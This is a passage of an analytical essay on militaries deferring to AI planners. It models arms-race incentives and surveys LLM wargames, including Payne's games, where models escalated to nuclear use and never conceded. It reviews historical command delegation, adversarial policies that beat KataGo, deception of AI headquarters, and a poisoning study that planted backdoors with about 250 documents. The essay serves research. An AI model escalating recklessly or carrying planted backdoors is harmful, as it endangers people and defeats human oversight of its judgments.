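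The second result sounds odd, but the numbers above can reproduce it. Suppose engineers halve the hazard *h*, from 3 to 1.5. A state that defers now loses 3.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 it gains. The assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which both states defer and each ends up at −5, whereas before the improvement they could have stayed at 0. The problem arises when AI is safe enough that each state gains by deferring, but still dangerous enough to leave both worse off when both do. If engineers could bring *e* and *h* close to zero, mutual deference would do hardly any harm.

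The published models differ on how information affects the danger of a race. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that both sides can become more careful when they learn that one is far ahead, but cut corners when they learn that the race is close. Scharre estimates that Chinese and American AI companies are six to twelve months apart, which would probably count as close.

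However, information about conduct can have a different effect from information about capabilities. A state might frighten its rival by proving that its planner was excellent, but proof that its generals still overruled the planner would lower the rival's estimate of *p*, which can only help in an assurance game. "Could rivals agree to keep humans in command, and check that they do?" discusses whether such proof is possible.

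### Wargames with human players

The size of *h* depends on what AI does in a crisis. No government has fully deferred to AI in a real crisis, so researchers have had to rely on wargames.

In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran a game in which people commanded forces in a future East Asian conflict where AI and autonomous systems were widely used. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. If real commanders did the same, reducing human control would itself become a threat, like moving troops to a border.

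The RAND game was a single game, and its machines were mostly forces in the field. An AI that plans a campaign has more time, and people have more chance to notice its mistakes. The game is therefore better evidence that fast machines can go beyond what their commanders intend than that AI strategists would start wars.

Concerns about automated opponents predate language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found nuclear use more likely in heavily computerised wargames than in others. One proposed explanation was that the programs gave too little weight to the non-material harms of war.

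### Crises run by language models

Rivera and colleagues ran the first well-known test of how language models behave in such games. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight fictional nations for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

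All five models escalated to some degree, even from the neutral start, and the escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The nations tended to build up their arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that their results depended on their prompts and were not strong evidence of how AI decision-makers would act in general. The models also date from 2023, so the study is now useful mainly for its method and the research it led to.

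One reply is that users can change how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored every action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37 at the normal randomness setting. It fell by 48 per cent when they removed almost all randomness from the output, and by 57 per cent when they told the model to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

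Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is fairly thin, since they used one model and ran each version ten times. The de-escalation prompt reduced nuclear actions to zero, but only from an average of 0.08 per nation in each simulation, or about six actions across ten games. Every version still escalated to some extent. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so they couldn't tell whether the calmer AI was a worse strategist. A military that feared defeat might well leave out the de-escalation prompt, and its rivals couldn't know. If it kept the prompt and trusted it, the lower hazard might tempt it to defer to the AI, as in the example of the engineers.

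Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used larger models and a much more elaborate crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. There were 21 games and 329 turns in all.

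Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly. After one side took a step at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which became all-out war under a rule that simulated accidents by randomly escalating some actions.

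GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it typically went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear attack, and it won six out of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the whole cause. If they are even part of the cause, a military that tested its planner in unhurried exercises could badly misjudge how it would behave under a deadline. Lack of time is also one of the main reasons commanders might defer to an AI.

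But Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. In a real crisis, a state doesn't automatically gain ground by making a bigger threat. The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. It is better evidence that safety training didn't prevent these models from using nuclear weapons when the rules rewarded it. A military could accidentally recreate those incentives if it chose among AI planners by how often they won simulated wars.

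The outcome depended on which AI models were paired, as well as on the rules. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, but when GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the two-state model, the hazard from two deferring states is twice the hazard from one. Payne's games suggest that it could be much more or much less, depending on which two systems face each other. A government that tested only its own planner would not learn how it interacts with a rival's.

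### A much lower figure

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got far more restrained answers from single questions. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They put every version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2 per cent of its answers and to threaten it in between 8 and 22 per cent.

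The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Payne reported results per game, while Jensen and colleagues reported them per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both sides chose an action every turn, so each game had about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, a little under half of all games would include at least one. Repetition could therefore explain a large part of the difference, and Payne's rules perhaps much of the rest. Even a low rate per answer could add up to a serious risk if a headquarters asks its AI for a recommendation every hour.

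The answers were also inconsistent. All five responses to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked the same question five times would notice this and might start to distrust the system, but a staff that had stopped questioning its AI would ask once and act on the answer.

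Results also varied with the country the AI was advising. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest rate of the nine nuclear-armed states. An earlier study led by Jensen, which Elbaum and Panter describe, found that older models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that one generation of models will have the same tendencies as the last.

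Jensen and colleagues caution that a single multiple-choice question does not approximate how anyone would use these systems, and that some differences between countries may reflect sensible strategy. They tested general-purpose models without the documents, tools and instructions that a military would add. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI, which is developing the Thunderforge planning system, though they say they do not endorse using language models to make nuclear decisions.

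Neither they nor Payne tested human leaders on the same problems. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the danger comes from the AI and how much from the crisis. Both cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did include people. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and small changes to the scenario changed the models' behavior. That suggests the hazard is above zero, at least for older models, but it doesn't provide a number for the formula.

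The simulations by Rivera and Payne also don't cover the start of a race. Both put AI in charge on every side, as if all the states had already deferred. The first state to defer would face a rival whose human leaders could hesitate, misread the AI's intentions or decide to wait.

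## Have rivals been pushed into giving up command judgment before?

Premise 4 is that rivals will see the gain and copy the practice behind it. No military has yet deferred fully to AI, so the evidence for or against this premise has to come from earlier changes in who plans wars and who decides to fight them.

### The Prussian general staff

In the nineteenth century Prussia maintained a permanent corps of officers who trained together, wrote war plans in peacetime and served beside field commanders in wartime. In June 1866 King Wilhelm I allowed the head of this general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send orders directly to the armies in the king's name. Prussia defeated Austria that summer, and in 1870–71 it led the German states to victory over France. The king remained commander-in-chief, but the judgment behind his orders was mostly Moltke's. The king's chief minister, Otto von Bismarck,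 complained that the staff kept him out of its councils. Wilhelm could still overrule the staff, and he sided with Bismarck when Bismarck and Moltke disagreed about shelling Paris.

Foreign armies then copied the general staff at very different speeds.

| Country | First big step | What came before it | How it departed from the Prussian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Staff, 1874 | Defeat by Germany | Until 1911, one general prepared the plans and another was due to command in war |
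| Japan | Staff, 1878 | Civil war | Began while French officers were still advising the army |
| Chile | War academy with a German instructor, 1886 | Victory over Peru and Bolivia | No conscription until 1900 |
| United States | Staff, 1903 | Badly organised war with Spain | Congress limited it to 45 officers |
| Britain | Staff, 1904–06 | Early defeats in the Boer War | Its chief sat on a council under a civilian minister |

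The United States and Britain took more than 30 years to adopt a general staff like Prussia's, and each did so only after performing badly in a war of its own. The American army gave its infantry Prussian-style spiked dress helmets in 1881 but didn't get a general staff until 1903. In Britain, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, a former war secretary, had argued in 1890 that a country with no designs on its European neighbours didn't need one.

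Japan went furthest in freeing its planners from politicians. Its staff answered to the emperor rather than the cabinet. The army's independence helped officers in Manchuria start a war in 1931 without the cabinet's approval.

### Why armies copy late or in part

The political scientist João Resende-Santos studied South American armies in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007). He argues that states copy whichever army has been most successful, and that the most threatened states copy soonest and most fully. Chile had hostile neighbours and hired a German officer in 1885. Argentina, which had a border dispute with Chile, opened a war college with German instructors in 1900. Brazil felt less threatened and hired a French mission only after France and its allies had won the First World War. Argentina's response to Chile is good evidence for premise 4, although it took about 15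 years.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification tests with Kahn, offers another explanation in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much a military must reorganise to use it. He calls a state's ability to meet both demands its adoption capacity. A state that lacks this capacity may ally with one that has it, look for a countermeasure or stay out of the contest. For example, few navies learned to operate large aircraft carriers, and the Soviet navy put much of its effort into submarines and missiles that could sink them.

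On this theory, good use of AI planners should spread slowly, because officers must learn what to ask of them and when to distrust them. Full deference requires much less, since a military that already has an AI planner could just stop checking its plans. A general staff needed an academy and a generation of graduates, so the slow spread of general staffs is weak evidence that deference would spread slowly.

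A general staff was also made up of people. A king could question Moltke, dismiss him or ask another general for a second opinion, and the king and his generals all had some idea of what defeat would mean.

### The timetables of 1914

By 1914 every major European army's war plans depended on railways. To mobilise, an army called up reservists and sent them to the front on timetables that staff officers had prepared in peacetime. The German plan began with an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège, so German mobilisation meant war almost at once.

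*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that a false belief in the power of attack helped to cause the war. Machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defenders, as recent wars had shown, yet every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a flawed mathematical proof that better guns favour the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets each minute. At ten shots a minute each, they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored that the defenders are shooting from cover at men in the open.

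States also imitated one another. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, observed in 1909 that Russia's enemies were preparing rapid and decisive blows, and concluded that "we also must follow this example." Such copying can spread a practice that doesn't work, as long as enough armies believe in it. Lacey compares his critics to the officers who mocked Jan Bloch, but many officers of that period shared Lacey's belief that the opening battles would settle the war.

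Van Evera also argues that leaders feared moving second. Officials in several capitals thought delaying mobilisation by one to three days would matter, and many apparently believed they could keep their first steps secret for a short but useful time. General Joseph Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed. Van Evera acknowledges that nobody can be certain of the leaders' motives, because direct evidence is scarce.

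Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that political leaders had kept control and knew what they were doing. In his account, the Russian government understood that general mobilisation would very probably mean war with Germany, and ordered it after concluding that war was coming anyway. The tsar could evidently still stop the timetable, since he approved the order on 29 July, withdrew it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day.

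Other historians also describe deliberate choices. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, argues that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, took a "calculated risk". He backed an Austrian war against Serbia, hoping to split Germany's opponents, and the gamble failed partly because Russia mobilised. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine?*, finds that decision-makers in every country recognised the hazards. The dispute continues, and an essay in an H-Diplo/ISSF forum expresses doubt that any scholarly consensus will last.

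Trachtenberg is more convincing about who made the decisions, but the planners had narrowed the choices beforehand. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser believed for a few hours that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, the younger Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that it was impossible. In 1913 his staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment, so the Kaiser still had the authority to decide but only one plan to approve.

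An AI planner might have helped him by drafting an eastern deployment within hours. The danger with AI is almost the opposite of a railway timetable's rigidity, because an AI planner could replace its plans faster than the leader's staff can test them. Officers can at least read a timetable and see where every train will go.

### Eisenhower's letters

Nuclear weapons created a different problem, because an enemy could kill the people authorised to order their use. In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower began to give commanders that authority in advance, a practice known as predelegation. He started with the air defence of the United States and signed a wider authorisation in May 1957. According to Burr (2001), who edited a collection of the declassified papers, the resulting instructions let certain top commanders respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on the United States or on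 major American forces abroad if the president was out of reach. For forces abroad, the attack didn't have to be nuclear. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or someone able to act for him.

Eisenhower spent years tightening the wording of the instructions. Only six or seven top commanders were to read them, and he thought that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". The website The President and the Bomb describes a 1957 draft that also limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that allies would learn of the instructions and try to restrict nuclear use or expel American forces.

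John F. Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the arrangement because they feared it would lead to an unauthorised launch, but Kennedy was reluctant to overrule a revered general (Blair, 2014, *Mad Fiction*). He did not revoke Eisenhower's letters or issue new ones. General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic bombers and missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, believed he could order a nuclear attack if he lost contact with the president. The documents also suggest that the instructions continued under Lyndon Johnson, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

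The Soviet Union did not follow the American example. Blair writes that its leaders rejected predelegation because it was anathema to a political system that controlled everything from the top. They may also have known little about the American practice, whose existence became public only in the early 1980s. Because of this secrecy, one condition of premise 4 was not met, but Blair's explanation suggests that Soviet leaders would have refused to copy the practice even if they had known about it.

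Eisenhower's reasons also differ from those in the argument for AI. He gave generals authority in case he was dead or unreachable, and never claimed that they would decide better than he would. A government that deferred to an AI planner would set aside the judgment of leaders who were alive and available.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A person still gives the order, but may have only minutes to decide and must rely on the sensors. National Security Archive (2019) traces the American version through declassified documents. The United States deployed radars in the early 1960s that could give about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, and added satellites in the early 1970s. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that launch on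 warning was the best military response to Soviet submarines that might destroy American missiles in their silos.

Several officials resisted launch on warning. According to a witness, the defence secretary Robert McNamara told a general that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. By the autumn of 1979 the Carter administration had added the option to the nuclear war plan. William Odom, a White House adviser, urged the administration to cancel it because the warning systems weren't good enough and the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, but his advice was disregarded. That November, the American air-defence headquarters received a false warning of attack. Ronald Reagan later signed a directive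 saying that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain about how it would respond. Lee Butler, a general who later commanded the strategic forces, said that in practice the system pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. George W. Bush criticised the high alert as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for reducing the option's role, but neither changed the posture.

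Historians disagree about the Soviet response. Blair says that Moscow followed the American lead. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says that a government commission reviewed nuclear strategy in the late 1960s and chose a strategy of absorbing an attack before retaliating. The Soviet Union expected enough of its missiles to survive, and its radars could not detect an attack early enough to leave much time for a decision. If there was an alarm, leaders could send a preliminary command that made a launch possible. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to retaliate. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union strengthened its forces so that it could retaliate while an attack was still under way, but Podvig says it still expected to wait for the first explosions.

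Podvig gives much more detail, partly from an interview with a Soviet arms specialist, and his account fits the technical limits of Soviet radar. The National Security Archive cautions that Soviet nuclear strategy is still largely undocumented, so the question remains open. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union went at least a decade without matching the best-known American step towards faster nuclear decisions.

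The procedure also makes the standard account of the most famous Soviet false alarm less convincing. On 26 September 1983, satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war. But even if his superiors had believed the alarm, under the procedure Podvig describes they would normally have waited for explosions, which would not have come.

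*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that states confident of surviving a first strike are less likely to integrate AI into their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Podvig's account of the Soviet choice fits that idea. In his account, the leaders could wait because they expected enough missiles to survive. A state confident that its army would survive the opening engagements might likewise feel less pressure to let AI run those engagements.

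Each superpower felt short of time because of the other's weapons, without needing to copy its command practices. The American proposal in 1968 was a response to Soviet missiles, and Soviet planners prepared for missiles that could destroy their headquarters. This suggests that a military could put pressure on its rival by fielding faster drones and missiles. The rival's officers may then have less time to judge a plan, even if the first military's own generals still judge everything.

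### Perimeter

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is the Soviet system that looks most like a machine in command. It was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* gives the usual account. Once someone switched the system on, it checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, then checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did and no further signs of attack appeared for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down. If the links were dead, it passed authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Special rockets would then fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the missiles.

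The evidence about the role of the people in the bunker is mixed. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical steps and everything else was automatic. He connected the system to an exercise in November 1984, when a communications rocket relayed a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan and the missile flew to a test range in Kamchatka. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, reports later interviews with former Soviet officials that raise the possibility of a fully automatic system but also raise doubts about whether the Soviet Union ever completed it.

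Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss an automatic mode. The idea was to activate it in a crisis and tell the adversary, to discourage a strike on the leadership. The documents show that the leadership did not give the idea enough support and that the system never operated in that mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

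This is the best available evidence that a person kept the decision, but it doesn't show how much judgment that person could use. Podvig himself says no outsider knows how much freedom the crew had. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from a book by Andrew Imbrie and Ben Buchanan, describes a low-ranking officer deciding whether it was doomsday. With the links dead and the instruments indicating explosions, that officer would have had few ways to check anything. Perimeter may have kept a human in the loop and still come close to the third step of the scale, where human approval is only a formality.

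The American counterpart also sent launch orders by rocket, but a person had to actively decide to use it, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. Blair argues that the United States achieved much the same result by giving its generals more authority. Both governments faced the possible loss of their leaders, and each chose the solution that suited its politics. The Soviet leadership trusted its subordinates less and relied more on machinery.

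Perimeter also had a much simpler job than an AI strategist. It applied conditions that its designers had set in advance, and it chose no aims. During earlier work on nuclear command, Soviet designers even set a target for the probability of an unauthorised launch, about equal to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody can set a comparable limit on bad strategy, because there is no agreed list of the ways a campaign plan can be bad. AI also poses a difficulty that Perimeter's designers didn't face. The 2023 commentary *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* explains that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that its assessments are right.

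### Copying without a war

Most armies that adopted a general staff did so after a war exposed a weakness, either their own or another army's. The Cold War did not test nuclear command in this way. The two superpowers ran different command systems for decades, and neither had to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Their survival could mean that both systems were good, that both were dangerous and the superpowers were lucky, or that the differences hardly mattered.

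Wars are confusing evidence too. Prussia won in 1871 partly because of its general staff, but also because of better artillery, larger numbers and French blunders, so an army that copied only the staff was partly guessing at what had won the war. Exercises are usually even weaker evidence, because the people who run them choose the rules.

Invented figures show how much weaker exercise wins could be than victories in war as evidence that a planner is good. Suppose a foreign analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival's AI planner is good. If a good planner would win 90 per cent of exercises and a bad one that happened to suit their rules would win 80 per cent, one win should raise the estimate only to 53 per cent. If a good planner would win 70 per cent of real wars and a bad one 30 per cent, one victory in war would raise the estimate from 50 to 70 per cent. Ten independent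 exercise wins would raise it from 50 to about 76 per cent, but exercises with the same rules aren't independent. A planner that wins the first because of a flaw in the simulation will probably win the other nine for the same reason.

Horowitz's work on strategic stability describes a typical cycle in which people overrate a new technology at first and may later trust it too little. A long peace gives them few chances to correct either mistake. Some governments might therefore ignore a good AI planner for years, as Britain and the United States did with the general staff. Others might adopt a bad planner because a rival has announced its own, as Sukhomlinov adopted the offensive because Russia's enemies had.

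## Can an enemy exploit a military that fully defers to an AI planner?

An AI planner's record in exercises shows how well it does against the opponents it faced there, but a real enemy may spend years looking for its regular mistakes. A planner can beat almost everyone and still be highly exploitable, meaning that an opponent who has studied it can gain a lot from those mistakes. A military that followed such a planner without question could lose a war because it deferred.

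### Strong on average, weak when studied

Suppose an attacker can advance along a northern or a southern axis, and the defender can properly guard only one of them. The attacker wins 20 per cent of the time against the guarded axis and 80 per cent against the other. If the defender's planner always guards the north, an attacker who can predict this will go south and win 80 per cent of the time. If the planner picks an axis at random with even odds, the attacker wins 50 per cent of the time whichever way it goes, and gains nothing by studying the planner.

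A planner's exploitability is the best possible opponent's result against it minus the result that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Perfect play here gives the attacker 50 per cent, so the predictable planner's exploitability is 30 percentage points and the randomising planner's is zero.

Exercises could easily rank the two planners in the wrong order. If the officers playing the enemy attack in the north 90 per cent of the time out of habit, the planner that always guards the north defeats 74 per cent of their attacks. The randomising planner defeats only 50 per cent, so a ministry would buy the predictable one.

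An enemy could find the pattern quickly. Suppose the enemy initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the planner randomises, a 25 per cent chance that it always guards the north, and a 25 per cent chance that it always guards the south. After seeing the planner guard the north once, the enemy has a 65 per cent chance of winning if it attacks the south. After seeing the planner guard the north five times in a row, that chance is 78 per cent.

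Real programs can differ in the same way. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared programs that play a digital card game. Some programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to beat them. The researchers ran that test only once for each defending program.

### The Go experiments

The best-known demonstration comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how the copy would respond to any position, but not the numbers inside its network. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

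The adversary loses to amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the best human level. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, describes the one trick the adversary used to win. It formed a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounded KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo had many chances to save them but didn't. Its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A commander who relied on such an estimate would have had almost no warning.

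KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals had practised against it and used it to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. A Go expert on the team then learned the technique from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time.

KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to the program's training data. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023, even when that version searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

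Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The original adversary had little or no success against any of them, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. The table gives results for defended programs that searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | How it worked | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions | KataGo practised from positions typical of the attack | 56% |
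| Repeated attack and defence | An adversary and KataGo took turns to improve, for nine rounds | 42% |
| A new type of network | The team built a Go program with a different internal design | 78% |

The defences did increase the resources needed for an attack, and searching more positions per move often helped. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round contest 81 per cent of the time when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent of the time when it searched 4,096.

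Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. But the attacker could always look for a new one, and the adversary that won 81 per cent of its games took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train its victim. They concluded that the offence-defence balance, an idea they took from Jervis, seemed to favour the attacker.

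### Stronger defenders

Both Go studies are a few years old, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. They suggested that other ways of training game-playing AI might produce fewer weaknesses, and later results in games with hidden information give this some support.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board wargame in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, over three weeks, which gave him time to look for weaknesses. He knew the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Strong play in Stratego requires a lot of randomisation, so Niemeijer had fewer fixed habits to find than an enemy facing a planner that always guards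 the north.

Programs have also beaten the best human players at a form of chess that hides most of the opponent's pieces, winning 16 games to 4 in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a game closer to war. Players of Generals.io raise armies on a map they can only partly see, and may feint on one flank to cover an attack on the other. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

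These results make it harder to claim that every strong AI has a fatal flaw that a clever opponent will find. But 20 games against one expert is a much weaker test than the one KataGo failed. KataGo's adversary trained for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, while professionals had played KataGo for years without discovering the flaw. So when human experts fail to exploit a program, that is only modest evidence that an enemy with a lot of computing power would fail too.

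### From the board to the battlefield

A Go-style attack is much harder to develop against a military planner, because a state can't fight its rival's planner thousands of times to learn how to beat it. The state would need a copy of the planner, or something close to one, and a simulation accurate enough that tricks learned there would also work in war. Sokota and colleagues hope for practical use only on problems that people can simulate quickly and accurately, and a whole war is probably not one of them.

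Predicting the AI planner's plan is easier than finding a trick that wins the war. An enemy with a copy of the planner could describe the current situation to it and see what it recommends. In the two-axis example, the enemy only needs to know which axis the planner will guard, and can work out its own response.

Getting a copy of a secret military system is hard, but many military systems now use commercial models, and Hegseth's memo orders the newest ones into service within 30 days of their public release. A foreign analyst can query the public version but can't see the military's own data, tools and instructions, which may change the model's answers a great deal. The Go results suggest that attacks carry over unevenly between related systems. Without further training, the program trained to beat KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent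 against another, ELF OpenGo. People who understood the trick adapted it much better and beat several other leading programs. An enemy might therefore find a general weakness in a public model and have its own officers work out how to exploit it in the military version.

Hidden information helps both sides. An attacker can't see whether the planner has been deceived, so it may commit its forces to a trap that hasn't worked. But it can also falsify the reports the planner works from. KataGo's adversary couldn't do this in Go, because it could only place stones or pass, not make KataGo register a stone that wasn't on the board.

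### Decoys, corrupted data and copied models

War on the Rocks points out that an enemy can exploit a deferential headquarters without touching its software, by placing decoy formations and false signals where its sensors will find them. A headquarters that has cut too many of its analysts may then process the false information quickly without recognizing the deception. The article calls the PLA's headquarters an inviting target for such deception because the PLA hopes AI will make up for weak officers.

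*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) explains that American doctrine aims to deceive the enemy commander who makes the decision. The enemy's sensors are normally just a way to get false information to that person. In a headquarters that defers fully to an AI planner, the false information only has to change the planner's output.

Suppose the planner in the two-axis example guards whichever axis its reconnaissance reports as threatened. If the reports are right 90 per cent of the time, the attacker wins only 26 per cent of the time, so the defender does much better than it would by randomising. If the attacker can make the reports wrong 70 per cent of the time, it wins 62 per cent of the time. The planner should still use the reports as long as they are right more than half the time, but an attacker with a copy of the planner could test beforehand which false reports change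 the plan, which it could not do with a human general.

A second route is to corrupt the data a model learns from. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much corrupted text this takes. They planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger, in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). One hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 or so documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

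The backdoor in the main experiments made the models produce gibberish, which any staff officer would notice. In smaller experiments, backdoors made one model switch from English to German and others comply with harmful requests. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a planner recommend a plausible but inferior campaign, which is a very different task. Further training on clean text also weakened the language-switching backdoor. However, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. A military that buys a commercial model also relies on training data it didn't choose and may be unable to inspect.

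An enemy that stole the planner would have even more access than Wang and colleagues gave their adversary, which had no access to KataGo's internal numbers. The enemy could test the stolen copy in as many situations as it liked, but the copy would go out of date. An attack that beat the latest KataGo did poorly against a much earlier version, which suggests that different versions have partly different weaknesses. A military that replaced its planner every month might therefore make an enemy's research less useful, though it would also have less time to find the new planner's faults. Replacement would not help against a weakness that persists across versions, as the surrounding trick did through several rounds of retraining.

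Finally, rivals may use similar models without stealing anything. Each could then ask its own planner what it would do in the other's place. People had already used the surrounding trick, or variants of it, against Go programs from several separate developers, and Tseng and colleagues then showed that their new type of network had the same weakness. They suspect the common cause is that these programs train mostly by playing against themselves, so they seldom meet strategies they wouldn't use.

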